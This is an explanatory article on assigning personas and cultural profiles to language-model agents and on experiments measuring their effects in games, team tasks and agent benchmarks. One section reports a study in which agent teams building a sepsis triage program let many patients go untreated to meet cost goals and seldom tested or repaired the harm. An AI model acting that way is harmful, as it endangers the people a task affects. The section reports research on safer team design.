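# Personas and Cultural Profiles in Language-Model Agents: Effects on Dialogue, Decisions and Group Behaviour

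## What is a persona or a cultural profile for an AI agent?

A persona is a description of the person an AI system should act as, such as a headstrong buyer, a nurse, a sixty-year-old woman or a resident of Guangzhou. Developers and researchers usually write this description into the language model's instructions, and occasionally they train it into the model. A cultural profile is a persona that assigns a nationality, a region, or a set of cultural values and norms. With different personas, copies of a single model can simulate a group of different people. Experiments are needed to determine how much these simulated people differ from one another and how closely they resemble real people.

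### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software draws one, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. In most products the input, or prompt, opens with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. A persona is normally part of the system prompt.

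An agent is a language model that takes actions or turns in a conversation towards a goal, usually with instructions and a record of past events. Definitions differ, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Under this broader definition, the prompt defines the agent and the underlying model is in principle interchangeable, so two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their prompts.

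A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. Each agent reads what the others write, so a persona in one agent's instructions can change how all of them behave.

Suppose two agents have to arrange a business dinner. One plays the supplier, who is hosting, and the other plays a visiting buyer from Japan. They exchange messages until they agree on a restaurant, a time, a guest list and who pays. The supplier's agent has no persona beyond its role, but the developer writes one for the buyer's agent.

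### Why a description of the speaker has any effect

A model learns to predict books, news articles and forum arguments, which are full of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model must have learned something about what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough such text, the model can produce a very large range of characters.

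The model computes P(next token | context), where the context is everything in the prompt so far. Adding a line such as "You are a Japanese purchasing manager" changes the context, and therefore the probabilities, without requiring any other change to the model.

A one-line prompt rarely specifies a single character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a rehearsed part, because many characters are consistent with the text at any point and each new sentence narrows the range. After "You are Japanese", the character could still be a Tokyo executive or a student in Sapporo. Once the buyer's agent has written "I will bring four of my staff", the character is much less likely to be a student.

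Besides the persona, the task (agree on a dinner, stay within budget) and the other agent's messages also influence what an agent writes. If the supplier's agent has been breezy and informal for ten turns, those turns also affect what a plausible eleventh looks like, and a single line of persona at the top may have little effect. Another influence is the helpful assistant, the character that developers build in after the first round of training and that appears when no one assigns a different one. Marks and colleagues think that much of an assistant's behaviour follows from that character, but they are unsure how fully it explains the behaviour.

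### Kinds of persona

A role persona gives the agent a function or a stake, such as that of a buyer, regulator or activist. A personality trait describes the agent's manner, such as headstrong, agreeable or anxious. A demographic persona assigns the agent a gender, race, religion or other social group. A cultural profile assigns it a nationality, a region, or values and norms.

These differ in how much information they give the model about the task. "Buyer" implies the goal of getting a low price, so it works partly as an ordinary instruction. "Headstrong" indicates how to argue. "Woman" and "Japanese" contain no instruction, so any effect they have must come from associations in the training text. Many experiments combine several of these in one sentence. If a headstrong Japanese buyer drives a harder bargain than the no-persona baseline (the same model on the same task with no identity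 assigned), the comparison alone doesn't show which of the three words was responsible.

A persona can also describe the user instead of the agent. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a common division of the field into role-playing, where the model acts as a judge or a nurse, and personalisation, where it tailors its answers to a particular person's background or history. A prompt's wording does not always make clear which is meant. The formats that *Whose Personae?* (2025) found in published experiments include "You are a person from New York City", which addresses the model, and "I am a woman", which looks like a user introducing herself.

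### What people use personas for

Simulation is probably the most ambitious use of personas. Social scientists run populations of agents to explore individual and collective behaviour. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes researchers who build "digital twins" of survey respondents from demographic attributes and collect the twins' answers instead of surveying people. Others put agents with different roles, such as an engineer, a regulator and a local resident, into one discussion, hoping they will raise objections a single agent would miss. Developers also have personas talk to each other to produce training dialogues for other models, and use personas to adapt assistants and advertisements to particular audiences.

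How a persona should be judged depends on its use. A simulated Japanese buyer is useful only if real Japanese buyers behave in roughly the same way, but a simulated activist in a discussion may make a good point even if no living activist resembles it.

### Ways to assign a persona

Nearly all researchers describe personas in plain language. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviewed 47 papers that simulate personas, and 44 of them used a written prompt. The other three used methods such as extra training. The written prompts vary a lot. Here are four made-up versions of the buyer.

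| Version | What the buyer's agent receives |
| --- | --- |
| Label | You are Japanese. |
| Biography | You are Keiko Mori, 46, from Osaka, head of purchasing at a company that makes pumps. You spent six years in Düsseldorf. You do not drink. |
| Value profile | Your values, on scales from 0 to 100: power distance 54, masculinity 95, uncertainty avoidance 92, and so on. |
| Norms | At a business dinner in Japan the host pays, the most senior guest sits furthest from the door, and nobody drinks before the toast. |

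The label "Japanese" doesn't specify the person's age, rank, region or time spent abroad, or whether nationality should matter at this dinner. The model fills in these details with what its training text associates with Japanese people and business dinners. Some of those associations may come from Japanese people describing their own habits, and some from etiquette guides for foreigners.

**The biography** settles Mori's rank and the wine, but not whether she expects the host to pay or whether six years in Germany changed her mind about it. How much of a biography is guesswork also depends on who wrote it. In one condition of *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a model receives a person's sex, age, education and income, and writes 120 to 150 words that add a name, a race, a personality, hobbies and a most memorable experience. These details are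 still guesses, made when the biography is written rather than when the agent plays the person. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, started from real people instead. They collected individual authors' posts from blogs, Reddit and Twitter, had a model summarise each author with evidence from the posts, and discarded about 30% of the summaries for poor quality, leaving more than 160,000 biographies.

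Adding biographical detail to a persona does not always help. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the model's country averages had no relation to the real ones (the median correlation across questions was -0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and the name alone gave the same result. Fuller profiles brought no consistent gain, and details of politics, education and income sometimes made the match worse. These findings concern national averages on survey questions, and a biography might well matter more to how an individual agent negotiates. Still, they suggest that most of a detailed persona's effect can come from the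 name of a country.

The numbers in a **value profile** come from surveys of people. The World Values Survey is an academic survey of beliefs about religion, politics, gender, trust and happiness. It has used a common questionnaire in over 90 countries since 1981, according to EUI's *World Values Survey*, a data guide from the European University Institute. Its eighth wave began in January 2024. The survey's joint dataset with the European Values Study, described in that study's *new dataset versions*, holds answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022. Researchers often reduce ten of the World Values Survey's indicators to two axes, which form the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (security first) to self-expression.

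The other common source is the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. As BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* recounts, Hofstede's pioneering study compared the national subsidiaries of one large international company. The current version of the framework gives each country six scores, roughly from 0 to 100:

- power distance: how far people accept hierarchy and unequal power
- individualism: personal autonomy as against loyalty to a group
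- masculinity: competition and achievement as against care and quality of life
- uncertainty avoidance: preference for rules and predictability
- long-term orientation: weight on the future, persistence and delayed reward
- indulgence: how freely people may gratify their desires

The buyer's profile uses Hofstede's scores for Japan, which don't describe how to behave at a dinner. The model has to turn "uncertainty avoidance 92" into behaviour, which might mean asking for the menu and guest list in advance or wanting everything confirmed in writing. It also has to apply a national average to one person. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed the second problem by treating each country score as a mean and drawing each agent's value from a distribution around it, so the 200 agents for each region differed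 from one another. They had to assume the distribution's spread.

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, specified people's values but not their country. They defined ten variables from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, and had a model describe a person for each of the 93,312 possible combinations, including a plausible country and occupation. Left to choose these details, the model placed most of the people in North America and Europe, most often in the United States, and gave about a fifth of them jobs in education.

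Researchers also use Hofstede's scores to measure how close a model is to a country. They give the model Hofstede's questionnaire, compute its six scores, and add up the absolute differences from the country's scores: D = Σ|mᵢ − cᵢ|, where m is the model's score and c is the country's. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A nationality label alone reduced the total distance by 13 to 22% for the United States, India, Japan and China. It increased the distance by about 4% for Iran and 14% for France, so a label can move a model's scores on this questionnaire away from those of the country it names.

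**The list of norms** relates most directly to the task. A developer can write it by hand or use software that searches a collection such as CultureBank, a database of norms drawn from social media posts, and pastes the matching entries into the prompt. The model still has to decide whether a norm applies, for example when the meal is just two engineers at a noodle bar, and what to do when the norm conflicts with something else, such as a company rule against accepting free meals. The list also doesn't include who the buyer is or whether she cares about these norms.

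Three more methods don't use a description. One is to show the model examples of real speech or writing, such as past emails from Japanese buyers, and let it continue in the same style, though it is unclear which features of the examples it should copy. Such examples, like survey answers and recorded norms, are a form of cultural grounding, which means giving the agent recorded material about a culture rather than only the culture's name.

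A second option is to change the interaction language, so that the two agents arrange the dinner in Japanese. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) separated the effect of language from that of the label by testing each model in English and in Chinese, each time with no label, an American label and a Chinese label. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found that models give different advice about personal conflicts when they answer in English "as a native speaker" of another language than when they answer in that language, so one method cannot replace the other.

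The last option is fine-tuning, further training on chosen examples, which stores the persona in the model's parameters so that it no longer depends on the prompt. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) argues that prompts about speaking style are not enough to hold a character through long conversations and changes of scene, and describes training sets built for this purpose, including one with 4,000 characters. A fine-tuned persona is harder to change, because it needs new data and another round of training, whereas a few words in a prompt can turn Keiko Mori into a Brazilian.

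### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

All four versions of the buyer are defined by nationality, which is a proxy for culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) sorts the proxies used in this research into demographic ones, such as region, language, religion, age or class, and semantic ones, which are domains such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. A study of Japanese table manners uses one of each. Most papers rely on only a few demographic proxies. *CultureMINE* (2026) found that 72.8% of the papers it surveyed used language as their main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and the remaining 5% used something else.

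In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that country can stand in for culture only if people within a country hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones. They pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. By Hofstede's own figure, country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in individual survey answers. Schools, laws and media are largely national, which gives some reason to expect values to differ by country, but some borders never followed a culture. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes.

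Their estimate inherits the weaknesses of Hofstede's framework, which grew out of a company survey that was not designed to study culture. The framework measures values but not customs, and customs such as table manners may well follow national borders more closely than values do. Hofstede also always maintained that the scores describe nations, not individuals. If so, a national score is a reasonable average for a group of simulated Japanese buyers but a poor guide to an individual such as Keiko Mori, who may have more in common at a business dinner with a head of purchasing in Milan than with a farmer in Hokkaido.

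## Does an assigned role change what an agent decides?

A persona can change how an agent writes without changing what it chooses. Games help separate these effects because every choice has a known payoff. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave agents role personas in an environmental policy game. When the payoffs favoured pollution, groups of agents with personas almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they were shown the payoffs. The effect is very large, but part of it probably comes from the experiment's design.

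### The environmental policy game

The game has four players, all running on the same model, and each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or does not, the activist campaigns or saves resources, and the citizen buys green products or cheap ones. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes, and each scenario gives every player a payoff for each outcome. The outcome is called a "green transition" if all four players take the environmental option and a "tragedy of the commons" if none does.

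Manoranjan and Gaikwad checked whether each outcome was a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, a* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative choice aᵢ,

uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and a₋ᵢ* is what the other three do. One of the scenarios is a debt crisis, in which the industrialist's payoffs include these:

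| What the other three do | Pollute | Produce cleanly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation, no campaign, cheap goods | 15 | −0.5 |
| Regulation, no campaign, cheap goods | 12 | 0.5 |
| Regulation, campaign, green goods | 9.5 | 3 |

The industrialist scores higher by polluting in all three rows, and in the five rows left out here. If everyone takes the environmental option, the industrialist gains 6.5 points by switching to pollution, so the green transition is not an equilibrium. The tragedy is an equilibrium, because the industrialist would lose 15.5 points by cleaning up and none of the other three can gain by switching. This is one of 12 scenarios, out of 53, in which the tragedy is an equilibrium and the green transition is not. The reverse is true in the other 41, such as one with a carbon tax of $200 a ton.

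The two-by-two experiment varied whether agents had a two-sentence persona and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. Four small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, played every scenario five times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached an equilibrium, first in the green-dominant scenarios (205 runs per cell) and then in the tragedy-dominant ones (60 runs per cell).

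| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3 / 0 | 74.6 / 0 | 96.1 / 0 | 16.6 / 90.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6 / 6.7 | 97.6 / 0 | 95.6 / 6.7 | 52.7 / 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 0 | 90.2 / 0 | 98.0 / 0 | 50.2 / 0 |
| Llama-8B | 100 / 0 | 99.5 / 0 | 97.6 / 0 | 93.2 / 0 |

In tragedy-dominant scenarios, such as a trade embargo that has made clean production impossible, none of the 240 runs with personas and visible payoffs reached equilibrium. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. Only the Qwen models reached the tragedy equilibrium in a majority of runs, and only when they had no personas and could see the payoffs. In green-dominant scenarios, however, showing the payoffs to agents without personas cut the rate at which Qwen-32B reached equilibrium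 from 96.1% to 16.6%.

### How much of this is due to the persona?

The no-persona prompt told each agent that it was a player in a strategic game and should choose by the payoff information. The standard personas lacked this instruction, so the comparison is partly between a persona and an order to follow the payoffs. The personas also leaned towards protecting the environment. The industrialist's persona ended with the risk that scandals would bring harsh regulation, the government's with the risk that inaction would lead to crises, the activist's with the danger of silence, and the citizen's with cleaner communities.

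Equilibrium is also a demanding measure, because it requires all four agents to make the right choice. If each followed its payoffs 80% of the time, independently of the others, the group would reach equilibrium in only 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs. An activist who always campaigned would reduce the rate to zero, even if the other three agents followed their payoffs. Something like this probably happened. With personas and hidden payoffs, all four agents took the environmental option in 45% of Llama's tragedy-dominant runs and 58% of Mistral's. With the payoffs shown, this never happened with any model, so at least one agent in each group chose differently once it saw the payoffs, even with a persona. In one sample, a Qwen-7B industrialist with a persona chose to pollute and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14.

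Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green, and conclude that personas bias which equilibrium agents select. But no scenario had both kinds of equilibrium, so this mostly repeats the finding that agents with personas failed in the tragedy-dominant scenarios.

Qwen-32B's collapse in the green-dominant scenarios is harder to explain. If the only effect of removing the persona had been to let the model follow its payoffs, it should have done well there too. A general tilt towards the selfish option would explain both results, and the phrase "strategic game" might be enough to cause that tilt. Alternatively, a table of 16 outcomes with four payoffs each may have been too much for the model to use properly. The records of the Qwen result are also inconsistent. The statistical analysis labels every equilibrium in the tragedy-dominant scenarios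 a tragedy, while the appendix tables count no tragedies, so some runs in those scenarios may have ended in a different equilibrium.

The wording of the personas also affected outcomes. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions, including a bare role label and a set of crude stereotypes, such as an executive who sees regulation as a threat. Across these versions, the same scenario produced 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes on average, and sometimes five. One version told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style, which would be a fairer comparison with the no-persona prompt. However, the count of different outcomes does not show whether this instruction made agents follow their payoffs again.

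The role labels and their actions stayed the same in every condition, so even an agent without a persona knew that it was choosing for the industrialist. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of having a role, because it measures the effect of describing one. It also did not include any large models.

### Trust games and Split or Steal

Simpler personas have produced clearer effects. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona or no persona, between November 2023 and January 2024. A sender with 12 points passes 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to a receiver, the game triples that amount, and the receiver chooses how much to return. If the two play only once, a purely self-interested receiver returns nothing, and a self-interested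 sender who foresees this sends nothing.

Without a persona, all three chatbots sent about half their points in the one-round game. ChatGPT-4 sent 23% as a selfish player and 73% as an unselfish one, while Claude sent 20% and 87% respectively. Bard's share changed much less, from 49% to 66%. Across all the games, changing the persona shifted the amounts sent 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model did.

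"Selfish" is almost an instruction to send fewer points, so a large effect is no surprise. The word gives less guidance on how to play over several rounds, and there the behaviour was erratic. Claude's selfish sender opened by sending 66% in a six-round game but only 18% in a version that a die roll could end early. In data from an earlier experiment, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14% when the partner returned 10% more. The chatbots barely reacted to their partners, although ChatGPT-4 reacted somewhat more consistently with a persona than without one. However, each chatbot played both sides, with 30 one-round games per request, so the players were not really separate agents.

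The choice of model had a more visible effect in an experiment with fuller biographies. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short personas in Portuguese. They include Pedro Silva, a car salesman focused on his own gain, and Catarina Neves, a primary-school teacher who keeps her word. Each persona played 15-round games against a partner running on GPT-4.1 mini. In every round, the two players talk and then choose at the same time whether to split or steal. Each gets 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Stealing always scores more in a single round, but a partner can retaliate in the next.

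About 74% of the 2,400 rounds ended with both players splitting, and fewer than 11% ended with one exploiting the other. Two of the four small models, phi4 and Ministral 3:3b, split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied more. Personas built around trust or duty cooperated most, and self-interested ones stole more often, as their descriptions would suggest. The "analytical" group had the lowest rate of mutual splits, but it contained only two personas, a detached thinker and a risk-taker. Each combination of persona, model and randomness setting had only one of the 160 sessions, so the evidence for the ranking of groups is weak. No agent played without a persona, so the results don't show whether the biographies changed the overall level of cooperation.

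### When an agent's beliefs and actions differ

A model's description of a character can also differ from how it plays that character. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models from 2024 which kinds of people are more trusting, then had them play 50 such people in a trust game. For each attribute, such as age, education or openness to experience, the study compared the model's predicted ranking of groups with their ranking by average amount sent. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed.

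The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was perfect for openness in all three models. For education it was negative in all three, between −0.10 and −0.60, so the personas that a model had described as more trusting tended to send less. Explaining the game before asking for predictions did not help. Some of these correlations are weak evidence. Citizenship, for example, has only two values in the test, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

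Mannekote and colleagues then put the model's own predictions into the prompt before it played. The median correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8B version, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2 27B. When they inserted a slightly altered ranking instead, all three models followed it poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. A researcher who wants to simulate a society in which older people are more generous, for example, may therefore not get one by writing that into the prompt. Over six rounds against a partner with a fixed strategy, most of the models also became worse at predicting their own moves the further ahead they had to look.

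What a model says can also differ from what it does when there is no persona prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) altered the internal activations of Qwen 2.5-7B along a direction associated with altruism. This changed how much money the model shared, but its rhetoric did not always change with its strategy.

### Turning a trait into a move

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested whether personas affect how well a model plays PERIL, a board game similar to Risk. Players place armies on a map, attack neighbouring regions and try to conquer the world. The study used 50 personas, ranging from a geopolitical strategist to a child laughing at a street performer. Before each game, the model set priorities from 0 to 100 for rules such as "attack the player with the most regions". The game software then drew moves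 at random, weighted by those priorities.

In one version, the model received the persona and set the priorities directly. In the other, it answered a questionnaire in character, and a fixed scoring key turned its answers into priorities. For example, agreeing with the statement "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions" raised the priority of targeting weak players and lowered that of targeting strong ones. Each run was a tournament of 1,225 games.

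Another model had rated how strategic each persona sounded. When GPT-4o set the priorities directly, this rating barely correlated with success in the game (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs). With the questionnaire, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.40. Mistral Small and Llama 4 mostly showed the same pattern, and the older Llama 3 showed it more weakly.

The questionnaire didn't make the personas more dependable in every respect. GPT-4o's final rankings barely agreed between the two questionnaire runs (0.28). The direct method's rankings agreed better (0.52), although they had little to do with how strategic the personas sounded. In one questionnaire run, a persona with a fear of throwing things away finished fifth, ahead of dozens of others. Some of the strategic knowledge may also come from the scoring key, since the model only had to decide whether its character would agree with a statement,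 and the key linked that answer to an attack.

*LUDOBENCH* (2026) found something similar in the board game Ludo, where most persona instructions had weak and unreliable effects. The strongest effect came from a "greedy" persona with a concrete goal, to advance towards home. Telling Claude Haiku to play safely had the opposite effect, raising its capture rate from 66% to 88% in positions where it could either capture a piece or make a safe move. Capturing a piece removes a threat, so the model may have treated captures as safe.

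Across these games, personas tend to have large effects when their wording comes close to naming an available move. A selfish sender sends less, and an activist who coordinates pressure for climate action can choose whether to campaign, but a genealogist's role has no obvious connection to attacking a neighbouring region. The model also matters, since phi4 kept splitting and Llama-8B hardly changed between conditions. None of these experiments varied how closely the persona matched a move while keeping the game and model fixed, so this explanation is a guess from quite different studies. If it is right, "Japanese" should usually change an agent's decisions less than "buyer" does.

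### Functional roles in working teams

A role can also come with an explicit duty, and evidence on this comes from much more capable models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

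The goals of catching 95% of sepsis cases and keeping costs low conflict. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost per patient would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money, and teams generally accepted more missed cases than single agents did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent, and about 35 points lower for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The gaps were small for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

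The researchers then had the manager name one of the eight coders as safety lead. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, but was given no biography or personality. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with the ordinary team. The single agent's advantage over the ordinary team was slightly smaller, at 24 points. The gain from adding a lead was 79 points for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.1.

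Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work for safety problems. It seems to have mattered that the responsibility belonged to one particular agent. Srinivasan and colleagues explain this as diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to attempt a repair when they saw patients going untreated. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. That share is less certain than the benefit itself, because the researchers assigned the team structures but only observed these behaviours.

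The safety lead had much less effect in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. It reduced the share of misinformation by only 1.5 points on average, which could be due to chance. The harm was also harder to notice in this task, and agents in ordinary teams discovered it in 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked better in both tasks, improving results by 8.5 points for the recommender and 32 for sepsis. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's score for ethical conduct. All these teams ran on Claude models, so other developers' models may respond differently to the same job title.

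## Does an irrelevant identity make an agent worse at its task?

An agent's assigned religion has nothing to do with whether its database query returns the right rows, so its score on such a task should stay the same whatever identity the prompt assigns. In practice, scores do change, sometimes by a lot. It is much less clear how much of the change comes from the identity, because most experiments compare a prompt that contains a persona with one that has no text in its place.

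The concern began with question answering, when *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 19 demographic personas on 24 sets of questions, on subjects from maths to law. Accuracy fell by more than a third when the model played a physically disabled person or a religious person. The stereotyping was often explicit, and 58% of the errors the model made as a disabled person were refusals to answer. The prompts encouraged some of this, since one included an instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. The study also had a control that later work often lacks, a persona called simply "Human". The model scored about the same with this persona as with none, so playing a persona did not by itself measurably reduce this model's accuracy.

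### Demographic personas on agent tasks

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, extended the question to agents that act. They used 23 personas, made up of three genders, six racial or geographic origins, six religions and eight professions. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, models from 2024 and 2025 that their developers have since replaced, worked through five benchmarks:

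- household chores in a simulated house described in text
- shopping on a simulated website
- a card game in which each side commands four fish with different abilities
- commands to a computer's operating system
- database queries

These tests ran each agent alone, so they didn't measure the effect of identity on how firmly an agent holds its position against other agents. *From Single to Societal* (2025) measured that effect.

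Two scripted turns before each task assigned the identity. The user told the model that from now on it was, for example, a person from Africa, and the assistant agreed and invited a question. The baseline runs left out both turns. The table gives each model's baseline score, followed by its lowest and highest scores under the six race and origin personas.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
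| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game | 78.2; 59.1–70.9 | 71.2; 45.0–77.0 | 61.7; 37.9–57.9 |
| Household | 52; 46–56 | 86; 86–92 | 72; 70–76 |
| Operating system | 34.0; 31.9–38.2 | 31.9; 31.9–38.2 | 45.8; 43.1–49.3 |
| Database | 50.7; 48.0–51.3 | 33.7; 32.7–33.7 | 55.7; 54.3–56.7 |
| Shopping | 58.2; 57.2–58.9 | 57.0; 56.7–58.5 | 60.6; 60.2–63.6 |

Cao and colleagues describe the operating-system and database scores as relatively stable, typically moving by 2 to 5%. Their headline result, a degradation of up to 26.2%, comes from DeepSeek-V3 playing the card game as a person "from Africa". Its score fell from 71.2 to 45.0, which is a drop of 26.2 percentage points, or 37% of the baseline.

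### Is it the identity or the extra text?

The persona runs add both an identity and two turns of conversation to the baseline, so any effect of the additional turns is counted as an effect of the identity. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a neutral prefix with the same wording, such as "From now on, you are a person," and the same scripted reply.

The lower card game scores seem to come partly from adding a persona prefix at all, whichever identity it names. All six race and origin personas lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, and five of the six lowered DeepSeek's. The average loss across the six was similar in the three models, at 10.8, 12.3 and 13.6 points. If neither the prefix nor the identity mattered, the baseline would have a 1 in 7 chance of scoring highest of the seven conditions in any one model, and a 1 in 49 chance of doing so in two given models.

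Whether a persona helps or hurts depends on the task, though. None of the six personas lowered DeepSeek's household or operating-system scores, and most raised them. In the card game, the prefix can't be the only influence, because DeepSeek did better than its baseline with the Jewish and Chinese Traditional personas, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with a Christian persona.

The card game comes from *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of agent tasks. An agent gets five attempts to produce a legal move in the required format, and it loses the whole game if they all fail. A prefix that made a model chattier or less careful about format could therefore make it lose more games without changing its strategy. Cao and colleagues don't report how many games ended because an agent used up its five attempts.

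Other experiments also suggest that some models react more to the presence of a persona than to its content. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described the user instead of the agent, adding one of 18 backgrounds to requests for help with programming puzzles. Every background improved GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, by 3.4 to 5.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.54 points on average. Stereotypes are unlikely to explain why all 18 backgrounds helped GPT-OSS-120B. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), demographic personas had very small effects on classification overall but always lowered Qwen3's performance.

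*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) came closer to a proper control by comparing expert personas with randomly chosen ones. In two models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, every persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. An expert persona matched to the task added little or nothing over a random one. The extra text itself seems to have prompted longer reasoning.

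### How large are the tests?

Cao and colleagues don't state how many tasks they ran, but their scores fit the size of AgentBench's test set, which has 50 household tasks, 144 operating-system tasks and 300 database tasks. The household scores are all even numbers, as they would be if each of 50 tasks were worth two percentage points. For the operating-system tasks, a score of 34.0%, for example, is 49 out of 144.

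With 50 tasks and a success rate of 52%, the standard error (the typical chance error in a score) is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50) = 0.071, or about seven points. For GPT-4o-mini, it is about four points on the operating-system tasks and three on the database tasks. Most of the changes on these three benchmarks are therefore small enough to be due to chance. Every persona presumably faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could detect smaller differences, but the published scores don't allow one.

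The card game is harder to judge. AgentBench's test set has only 20 games, and the score is 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate, so one win adds 3.5 points before counting damage. If Cao and colleagues used those 20 games, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of at least ten points, and the 26.2-point fall is about two and a half standard errors. Across the 69 comparisons (23 personas on three models), chance alone would produce about one gap of that size. But DeepSeek's score also fell 23.4 points with the Asian persona and 22.7 with the Christian one, and Qwen3's fell 23.8 with the White one. These falls share baselines, so they aren't independent, but together with the consistent direction they make pure chance unlikely, and something in the prefix probably does hurt play in this game.

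### Do the results follow stereotypes?

Cao and colleagues interpret several of the differences as human stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o-mini solved 26 of 50 household tasks at baseline, 23 as a man (88% of baseline) and 28 as a woman (108%). Even if the man and the woman differed on only five tasks, which is the most favourable case for the stereotype, all five would favour the same persona by chance one time in 16. The non-binary persona did best of all, with 29 tasks, which no familiar stereotype about housework predicts.

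The results for professions come from the same 50 tasks, and the effects differed between models. GPT-4o-mini did worst as a labourer, which fits a stereotype about status. DeepSeek did better as a doctor, while Qwen3 did best as a student and got worse as a developer.

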